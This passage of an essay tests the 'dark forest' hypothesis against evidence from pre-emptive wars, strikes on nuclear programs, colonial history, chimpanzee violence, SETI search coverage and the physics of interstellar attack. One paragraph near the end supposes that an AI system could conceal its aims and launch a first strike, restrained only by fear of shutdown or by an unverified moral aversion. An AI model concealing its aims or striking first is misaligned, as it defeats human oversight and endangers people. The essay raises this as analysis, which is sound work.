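Fear of an imminent attack has seldom led governments to strike first, even though they have had far more at stake than players in a laboratory. The political scientist Dan Reiter (1995) looked for wars that began mainly because the attacker expected its rival to attack very soon. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), he found only three since 1815: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces during the Korean War, and the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) counts 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997, so Reiter's three are about 4% of the total.

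Reiter thinks leaders know that a crisis can push them into a war they don't want, so they use diplomacy to defuse it. Diplomacy requires a rival they can talk to. A government planning an attack also tends to hide its plans, so its victim gets no warning and can't pre-empt the attack. Secrecy is a less comforting explanation for the rarity of pre-emptive wars, because it doesn't prevent the attacks themselves.

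Even a government that has been warned of an attack may decide not to strike first. Israel made that choice with Egypt in October 1973. RAND concludes that the political damage abroad would have outweighed a considerable military advantage. Egypt and Syria then attacked, and Israel survived being hit first, which Liu's civilizations could not expect to do.

### Disputes over the count

Some scholars think Reiter's count of three pre-emptive wars is too high, because the great powers of 1914 may have gone to war mainly to keep their promises to allies. Stephen Van Evera thinks Reiter missed some cases, and adds that the few pre-emptive wars were devastating.

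If fear did drive Germany in 1914, so did a mistake about weapons. German planners thought they could beat France or Russia but not both at once, so they wanted to defeat France before Russia was ready. Nearly every army in Europe believed that attacking was easier than defending, although machine guns and barbed wire had made defending easier. Ou's threshold implies that leaders who overrate their weapons this way will strike at a level of danger where they should still wait.

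Lindley gets a much higher number with a different method. He uses databases that label each state in a war as either revisionist, meaning it wanted to change the existing order, or content with that order. When a contented state attacked a revisionist one, he infers that the attacker acted out of fear. He counts 15 such wars, or 19% of the total. Another 11 wars have less obvious motives, and including them all would raise the share to 33%. His best estimate is 29%.

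The method produces some odd results, such as counting the American war in Vietnam. It also can't distinguish pre-emptive wars from preventive ones, because the databases don't record how soon the attacker expected trouble. If Reiter and Lindley are both roughly right, most wars that states began out of fear were preventive.

The 15 frightened attackers were also fairly weak. On average they held 45% of the two sides' combined power, while revisionist states that attacked contented ones held 70%. The frightened attackers won seven of their 15 wars, compared with 35 of 53 for the revisionists. The difference in win rates could easily be due to chance, though the difference in power is less likely to be. Liu's hunters fire from a position of strength, but the frightened states often attacked rivals at least as strong as themselves.

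### Great powers that feared decline

RAND lists eight wars since 1792 that one major power began at least partly to prevent its own relative decline. They include Prussia's wars against Austria and France, Japan's attack on Russia in 1904, and, in 1941, Germany's attack on the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on the United States. The political scientist Jack Levy writes that such wars are mainly about power and only secondarily about the particular dispute. The motives are often mixed. Hitler, for example, feared Soviet growth but also wanted Soviet land.

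Prussia and Japan won their earlier wars, but Germany's attacks in 1914 and 1941 and Japan's in 1941 all ended in defeat. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 to stop it from becoming too strong, and four years later Soviet troops were in Berlin. A preventive war can therefore bring about the outcome the attacker feared.

Eight wars are also few compared with the number of times one power has gained on another. In the decades around 1900, the United States overtook Britain, and Britain settled its disputes with the Americans instead of attacking them. This fits Powell's model, which predicts war only when the declining power would lose more from the shift in power than fighting would destroy.

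### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and expected a hostile rival to acquire them, so Korhonen used it as a model for an interstellar attacker. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon, notes that Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both voiced the reasoning for acting against the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted. The United States did not attack. According to the study, the main reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting a war, and the idea was also less persuasive because the diplomat George Kennan saw Stalin as much less reckless than Hitler.

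Moral aversion to a first strike is hard to separate from doubt that it would work. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. NSC 68, a secret American policy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war on both grounds, judging that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet government give in and that most Americans would find such a war unacceptable. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. American leaders never had both a nuclear monopoly and a force they were confident could finish the war.

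The case weakens the claim that a strong state must destroy a dangerous rival while it can. It is less useful for judging what the United States would have done with a weapon that was sure to work against a target that could not retaliate.

### Attacks on nuclear programs

Attacks on nuclear programs are the closest precedent for the proposals to sabotage AI projects, because in both cases a state tries to stop a rival from acquiring something that could change the balance of power. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* finds more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars or in the long confrontation with Iraq that followed the 1991 Gulf War. Peacetime attacks are much rarer, but governments have planned quite a few.

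| Possible attacker and target | When | Attacked? | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Early 1960s | No | Officials thought the military costs too high |
| Soviet Union and South Africa | 1970s | No | The Soviet Union asked the United States for help and did not get it |
| Israel and Iraq | 1981 | Yes | One main reactor |
| India and Pakistan | 1982–87 | No | Officials feared foreign condemnation |
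| United States and North Korea | 1994 | No | High expected costs, then a diplomatic deal |
| Israel and Syria | 2007 | Yes | One unfinished reactor |
| United States and Syria | 2007 | No | President Bush feared the political reaction |

Fuhrmann also mentions Egyptian plans against Israel in 1967, Pakistani plans against India in 1984, and South Korean plans against North Korea in 1991. That makes ten pairs of countries in which one seriously considered a peacetime attack on the other's program. In two of the ten, or 20%, it attacked. Adding the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in 2025 raises the count to four out of twelve.

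Both figures apply only to governments that were already seriously considering an attack. Britain and France built nuclear weapons without any ally planning to stop them, so the rate for all nuclear programs would be much lower.

The clearest pattern is that states are more likely to plan or carry out attacks on nuclear plants in countries that they have a history of violent conflict with, or that have authoritarian governments (Fuhrmann). Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, for example, partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. These attackers care a great deal about a rival's likely intentions, which the dark forest argument treats as unknowable or irrelevant.

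In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) tested several explanations for why states attack nuclear facilities, using cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states did so or seriously considered it. They found that expected retaliation and condemnation did not deter states, which would accept serious consequences if they saw a grave enough threat. According to FORRT's replication record for the study, Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict. Because they used the same data, their result confirms the calculation but doesn't test whether the cases were well chosen.

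This result is hard to reconcile with the reasons leaders gave for not attacking. India's government feared that "the international community would condemn us," and American officials worried about the consequences of a war with China or North Korea. Perhaps the perceived threat determines which programs governments make plans to attack, while the expected consequences influence whether they carry the plans out.

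A change of leader can matter too. Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his government considered using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against the program. Lyndon Johnson was less alarmed, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark attributes such differences to the beliefs about nuclear weapons that leaders bring into office. By 1972 the United States was improving its relations with China, partly to counterbalance the Soviet Union. If Kennedy had attacked, he might have ruined the chance of a useful partnership while trying to prevent a war that never happened.

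### What the strikes achieved

Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in 1981 gave Iraq a strong reason to hide its nuclear work, which made later attacks less likely to succeed, even though the raid itself looks like an ideal preventive strike. It destroyed the center of Iraq's nuclear program in one raid, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and did not start a larger war. Iraq then worked on enriching uranium in secret. When American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in 1991, they missed some facilities, partly because the United States did not know where these were or even that they existed.

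Iran learned to spread out its facilities. Fuhrmann names six sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set Iran's program back significantly. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each site, the chance of destroying all six is only 53%. American and Israeli leaders discussed such an attack for years without carrying it out.

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. The United States joined on June 22 by bombing the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel called its attack pre-emptive, but Iran did not yet have a nuclear weapon, so in the terms used here the attack was mostly preventive. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, but it did not close the Strait of Hormuz during the twelve days of fighting, as many feared it would. Afterwards,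 international inspectors could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched almost to weapons grade.

This case shows that a cancelled attack is not necessarily evidence of lasting restraint. For more than a decade, Iran would have appeared in the table as a country that its rivals had considered attacking but left alone. In some of the other cases marked "no," the attack may also have been only postponed.

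### What happened when Europeans arrived

People who warn against contacting aliens often point to the European conquest of the Americas. It shows how badly contact can go for the weaker side, but most of the harm did not come from fear of future rivals. Smallpox, measles and other diseases, which could not spread by radio, killed enormous numbers of people, mostly without anyone intending it. Conquest, forced labor and the loss of land did much of the remaining damage, usually for gain. In Mexico, the Spanish wanted gold, land, workers and converts, and had no reason to fear a future Aztec attack on Spain.

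Fear did play a part once the invaders had arrived. In 1519, Hernán Cortés and his allies massacred people in the city of Cholula, and he claimed that they had been about to ambush him. In 1811, William Henry Harrison marched on Prophetstown, the center of a growing Native American confederacy, while its leader Tecumseh was away looking for more allies. But in both cases the attackers had come to take land or wealth, so their fear was largely a result of their own expansion.

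Liu's argument better fits the people who were already there. In 1621, the Wampanoag made an alliance with the small, hungry colony at Plymouth. Fifty-four years later, the colonists were strong enough to defeat them in a terrible war. In hindsight, a preventive attack on the colony can look like the safer choice.

However, the Wampanoag had just lost many people to an epidemic, and they wanted help against a neighboring people, the Narragansett. A weak newcomer can be a useful ally against a strong rival nearby. Striking the few strangers within reach also does little good if most of their civilization is somewhere else. Destroying one colony would not have stopped more ships from coming. Columbus left 39 men at a fort on Hispaniola in 1492, and all of them were dead when he returned the next year with a much larger expedition.

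Colonial history offers more support for hiding. Some groups in the Amazon still avoid outsiders after violence and disease devastated their neighbors. Hiding has helped protect them from outsiders who want their land or timber and do not fear them. So hiding can make sense whether the other side acts out of fear or greed.

### When an attack is almost free of risk

States usually attack rivals that can fight back, so their wars are a poor guide to what happens when the victim is helpless. Killings among chimpanzees provide some evidence about that case. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) collected five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and found 152 killings that researchers had observed, inferred or suspected. About two thirds involved attacks on members of other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one. Human interference, such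 as feeding the animals, did not explain the pattern.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that chimpanzees kill lone rivals because a large party can do so with very little risk, and each death weakens the neighboring group. The attackers may also gain land. After a long series of killings, the chimpanzees at Ngogo in Uganda expanded their territory by about a fifth.

This suggests that attacks this safe can happen without a chain of suspicion. Attackers don't have to wonder what the victim thinks of them, and a modest gain is enough to make killing worthwhile. The strong civilizations in Ou's reasoning model treated much smaller neighbors similarly.

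But low risk does not always lead to killing. Wilson and colleagues also examined four bonobo communities and found only one suspected killing, though bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are. Students in the button game also left helpless strangers alone, but they had nothing to gain by attacking. The appeal of a very safe attack seems to depend on what the attacker wants and how it feels about killing, and nobody knows either about aliens.

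### Missing cases and missing restraints

The counts by Reiter and Lindley cover wars between recognized states, so they leave out most colonial campaigns and massacres of stateless peoples. Those are the conflicts where one side was weakest. The counts are therefore better evidence about rivals of similar strength than about a far more advanced civilization and a planet that has only just discovered radio.

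Motives are also hard to establish afterwards. Almost every attacker claims self-defense, and a successful strike can destroy the evidence of a threat, according to the Office of Net Assessment study. The study also argues that people forget wars begun out of fear because they don't want to credit dictators with reasonable fears or admit that democracies planned to attack. Cancelled plans are even easier to miss, since the documents may stay secret for decades. Finding more of them would lower the share of known plans that governments carried out.

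Some of what restrained these governments would not exist between civilizations around different stars. Israel could destroy a single reactor and leave the rest of Iraq intact, but a civilization that sees only a distant planet may have no way to attack one program on it. India had to consider what other countries would say, while a hidden civilization has no reputation to lose. Distant civilizations would also have no shared past, so they would have neither the history of violence that made some nuclear programs look so threatening nor the experience that lets Britain live without fear of French bombs.

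AI systems on Earth would have more opportunities for limited attacks and for contact with each other, but they might lack other restraints. A system that conceals its aims cannot be shamed by exposure as a government can, though it could still be deterred if exposure would lead people to shut it down. If moral aversion kept the United States from using its nuclear monopoly, the risk of a first strike by an AI system depends heavily on whether the system has a similar aversion. It may have picked up some of that reluctance from human writing, but nobody can yet verify that the reluctance would hold when a strike looked safe.

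## What astronomical observation can show

The only evidence we have about civilizations around other stars is what reaches our telescopes, whereas historians can sometimes read the plans of a government that decided not to attack. Astronomers have so far confirmed no *technosignature*, an observable sign of technology such as a radio signal or waste heat. How much this supports the dark forest argument depends on how thoroughly they have searched and how surprising it would be to find nothing if nobody were hiding.

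### How little astronomers have searched

A radio signal from another civilization could come from any direction at any frequency, and it might repeat every second or once a century. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, a 2018 paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), Wright, Kanodia and Lubar combined eight such properties into one search space and calculated how much of it several large radio programs had covered. The fraction was about the volume of a large hot tub or small swimming pool compared with that of all Earth's oceans. A 2010 estimate, repeated in *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), used a somewhat different space and put the fraction searched at 5 × 10⁻²⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, depending on whether a transmitter lasts 100 years or 3 billion.

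The search has sped up since then, mostly because of Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million program that began in 2015. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes early surveys of about a thousand nearby stars. The program now has a system at the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa that searches for signals while other astronomers use the telescope. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (Czech, MacMahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system has observed about 360,000 different objects and adds about 29,000 a month. At that rate, observing the 32 million stars on its main list would take about 90 years.

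Each observation lasts less than five minutes, so a transmitter that pointed at us for one day a year would be pointing elsewhere during nearly all of them. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that a systematic search would have to watch 1.8 billion catalogued stars continuously and at all wavelengths. MeerKAT has covered 0.02% of that number. Czech and colleagues are still analyzing the data, so nobody can yet count those stars as silent.

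Breakthrough Listen's best candidate so far, BLC1, was a narrow radio signal in observations of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It was the first to pass all the program's checks, but researchers then found similar signals in data from other parts of the sky, which meant that the source was human. Searches for lasers have also found nothing. In 2017, Nathaniel Tellis and Geoffrey Marcy reported no laser light in the spectra of 5,600 stars, and a later search for brief flashes with the VERITAS telescopes in Arizona found none.

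Searches for waste heat are a better test of the dark forest, because a civilization can stop transmitting much more easily than it can hide its heat. Project Hephaistos looked for Dyson swarms among about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years, and in 2024 reported seven candidates that gave off excess infrared light. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026, *Project Hephaistos*) observed two of them with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases, the extra infrared came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star, which an older telescope could not distinguish from the star. They think similar galaxies could explain all seven.

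*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) mentions three more candidates, so this search is not quite finished. If all three are natural, and if the search would have caught most swarms that capture a tenth of their star's light, then fewer than about one nearby star in a million has such a swarm. That would be a much stronger result than the radio silence, but it would apply only to civilizations that build on an enormous scale.

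### How much the silence supports a dark forest

Suppose someone gives the dark forest a probability of 5% before looking at the sky. If it is real, the chance of finding nothing so far might be 95%. If it isn't, the chance might still be 80%, because the galaxy may be empty, its civilizations may be short-lived, and the search has barely begun. Bayes's rule then gives the probability after finding nothing:

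P(dark forest | silence) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.059

In this example, silence is only about 1.2 times as likely in a dark forest as otherwise, so observing it raises the probability of a dark forest from 5% to 5.9%. To raise it to 50%, silence would have to be 19 times as likely.

*Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection* (2023) points out that there may be no signals to find, which limits how much a longer search would help. If half of the remaining 95% probability goes to an empty galaxy, the chance of silence without a dark forest is at least 50%, however long the search. A perfect search that found nothing would therefore raise the probability of a dark forest to only about 9%.

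A detection would have a larger effect. With the same numbers, the chance of a confirmed signal is 5% in a dark forest and 20% otherwise, so finding one would cut the probability of a dark forest from 5% to 1.3%.

These inputs are invented, and the result depends most on the 80%. Someone who is sure that civilizations are common and would normally be obvious might put it at 10%, in which case silence raises the probability of a dark forest to 33%. The argument from silence is therefore persuasive mainly to people who already find the Fermi paradox very puzzling.

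### How far away Earth is visible

Hiding can explain the silence only if it is possible. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away a copy of our civilization could detect us with instruments that we have or are developing.

| Sign of technology | Maximum distance |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, used to study asteroids and planets | 12,000 light-years |
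| NASA's transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 light-years |
| Nitrogen dioxide, mostly from burning fuel | 5.7 light-years |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 light-years |
| City lights | 0.036 light-years |

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, is 4.2 light-years away, just beyond the range at which our phone signals could be detected. The radar figure assumes that the listener spends an hour inside a narrow beam, but in practice the beam sweeps past, and no radar signal has yet traveled even 100 light-years. Still, a beam aimed at the sky can be detected about 3,000 times as far away as phone signals, which supports the claim by opponents of Active SETI that a targeted message is more dangerous than ordinary leakage.

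A civilization could therefore hide its technology fairly well from observers like us by giving up a few powerful transmitters. Better receivers would change this only slowly, because the maximum distance at which a receiver can detect a given signal grows with the square root of its sensitivity. A receiver 10,000 times as sensitive as ours could pick up our phones from 400 light-years away.

The heat from our machines is also easy to miss, since it is less than 0.02% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, doubts that we would ever make the effort to hide. He says in *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?* that nobody has given the slightest thought to turning off all the radars.

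Life is much harder to hide than technology. Sheikh and colleagues leave out oxygen because it is a sign of life rather than technology. It makes up a fifth of our atmosphere, and plants and microbes keep replacing it. NASA is planning a telescope, the Habitable Worlds Observatory, to look for such gases on about 25 planets around nearby stars. A civilization slightly ahead of us could look for them on Earth. Oxygen began to build up here about 2.4 billion years ago, so light carrying evidence of it has had far more time than it needs to cross the galaxy.

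### The forest is not very dark

Noah Smith, the economics writer behind Noahpinion, makes the main point that an advanced civilization doesn't have to wait for a careless broadcast, because space is mostly transparent. It could build enormous telescopes, or send probes, and check every star. If Liu were right, the strongest civilizations would do this and destroy whatever they found. Humans are technologically backward by their standards and are still here, so Smith concludes that nobody is doing it.

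Smith counts a view as really detailed only if it shows features a centimeter across. He estimates that seeing them from 10 light-years away would take an array of telescopes as wide as Saturn's orbit. But spotting a structure a kilometer across from that distance would take an array only about 50,000 kilometers wide, or four times Earth's diameter. The smaller array seems well within reach of anyone who can attack another star.

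Smith also asks who would do the killing if fear kept everyone from building anything visible. This is a good question about Liu's hunters, who have to be both inconspicuous and extremely powerful. The answer depends on how much energy an attack takes.

Andrews's argument is strongest against hunters who would destroy any life they found, as Berserkers would. He quotes the planetary scientist Ian Crawford, who calls this the "nightmare scenario". If such destroyers reached a visible living planet every 500 million years on average, Earth would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving the 2.4 billion years it has had oxygen in its atmosphere. Our survival alone can't rule them out, since we could not have observed our own absence, but anyone who believes in them has to accept that Earth has been very lucky.

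A defender can reply that microbes are not worth attacking. They threaten nobody, most of them may never evolve into anything that does, and an attack could expose the attacker. They are also hard to kill. The asteroid that struck Chicxulub in Mexico 66 million years ago killed off the dinosaurs, but plenty of life survived. Boiling the oceans would take roughly 40,000 times as much energy as that impact released.

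This reply is reasonable but conflicts with the rest of Liu's argument. In Ou's reasoning model, the attacker's loss from launching a strike is 0.0005 times its loss from extinction. If the loss is that small and the strike is certain to work and impossible to trace, destroying a living planet makes sense whenever the planet has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of eventually producing a deadly rival. Nobody knows whether Earth's chance looked higher or lower than that a billion years ago. For almost 400 million years, though, forests have changed the color of the light Earth reflects, so an observer would have known that life here had gone well beyond microbes.

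A hunter that spares microbes also has to react quickly when technology appears. From 100 light-years away, it could not hit us until at least 200 years after our first radio transmissions, which is far too long to wait if the technological explosion is a real danger. The hunter could save time by leaving a probe in each living system, but a probe here would have detected our radio more than a hundred years ago. Hunters that ignore microbes are therefore consistent with Earth's long survival only if they give new civilizations some time, which Liu's hunters do not.

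### What an interstellar attack would take

*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* examines an attack on ships travelling near the speed of light. Time on board passes 10,000 times more slowly than outside, which lets passengers cross the galaxy within a lifetime. At that speed, hitting a stationary 100-kilogram object would release about as much energy as the Chicxulub impact. An enemy could therefore attack a ship by leaving rubble in its path, without needing a fast weapon.

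The ship would have trouble dodging, since even a year of sideways thrust, measured in outside time, would move it less than 50,000 kilometers off course. But after a journey of one light-year, it would arrive only 0.15 seconds behind its own light, so the enemy would have to know its route in advance to aim at it.

New enemies would also seem to the travelers to appear very suddenly. Humans took about 10,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to launching interstellar probes, but only about a year would pass on board in that time. The paper concludes that such travelers would have a strong motive to hide. Hiding might be difficult, though, because accelerating one asteroid-sized ship takes up to 10²² watts, about 500 million times humanity's power use.

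Attacking a planet reverses the situation, because the weapon has to supply the speed. The table shows how large a projectile would need to be to match the energy of the Chicxulub impact, taken here as 10²³ joules, and how much warning a target 50 light-years away would get if it saw the launch.

| Speed of projectile | Energy per kilogram, in megatons of TNT | Mass needed | Longest possible warning |
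|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 0.1 | 220,000 tons | 450 years |
| 50% | 3.3 | 7,200 tons | 50 years |
| 99% | 130 | 180 tons | 6 months |
| 99.9999995%, as for the ships above | 215,000 | 0.1 tons | 8 seconds |

In every row, the attacker must supply at least 10²³ joules, about 160 years of humanity's present energy use. A civilization with a full Dyson swarm would collect that much in less than a millisecond, but it would glow brightly in the infrared. One that used only 100 times as much energy as we do could save enough in about 30 years by setting aside 5% of its supply, if it wasted none. None of our searches would detect it. This partly answers Smith's question about who would do the killing. A civilization small enough to hide can still occasionally devastate a planet, though it could hardly police a galaxy.

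Planets follow predictable orbits, but they are small targets. Earth moves by its own diameter every seven minutes. To hit Earth, a projectile that flies for 100 years at half the speed of light would need an average speed accurate to about one part in seven million, or it would have to steer on the way. Steering takes fuel and gives off heat, which could reveal the weapon.

Destroying a planet also doesn't destroy a civilization that has left it. A weapon launched from 50 light-years away at half the speed of light would arrive 150 years after the events that prompted the attack. By then the target might have many settlements in space, each requiring its own weapon. A habitat that changed its speed by one meter per second just after the launch would be millions of kilometers from its expected position when the weapon arrived. This gives attackers another reason to strike early, but as Korhonen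 argued, they can rarely be sure how far the target will have spread by the time the weapon arrives.

### Observations that would favor or weaken the argument

Some discoveries would be evidence about hiding and others about striking.

| Observation | Hiding | Striking |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen on several old planets near us | Almost no evidence either way | Strong evidence against hunters who destroy all life |
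| Industrial gases on a planet that sends no radio signals | Weak evidence for, since its inhabitants may simply use cables | Almost no evidence either way |
| A large, old Dyson swarm | Strong evidence that some civilizations don't hide | Strong evidence against hunters nearby |
| A galaxy that an expanding civilization has visibly rebuilt, as in Hanson's model | Strong evidence against it as a general rule | Evidence that hunters there failed or never existed |
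| A signal that lasts for decades and then stops | Weak evidence for | Weak evidence for, since the senders may have destroyed themselves or changed technology |
| Several inhabited planets with damage from very fast projectiles | Evidence that hiding would be wise | Strong evidence for |

Astronomers will probably be able to look for oxygen on other planets first, since the Habitable Worlds Observatory could launch in the 2040s. Finding old planets with life would also avoid a problem with using Earth's own survival as evidence, which is that we could not have observed Earth's destruction. We could have observed that the other planets had been destroyed or were absent. Finding them would not show whether hunters attack technology. Only the discovery of a civilization that had been visible for a long time could settle that.

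Attacks would be very hard to see. If a projectile released 10²³ joules in one second, the flash would add less than 0.03% to the light of a Sun-like star during that second. Surveys that measure a star's brightness every few minutes would almost certainly miss it, so the lack of reported attacks is very weak evidence that none happen.
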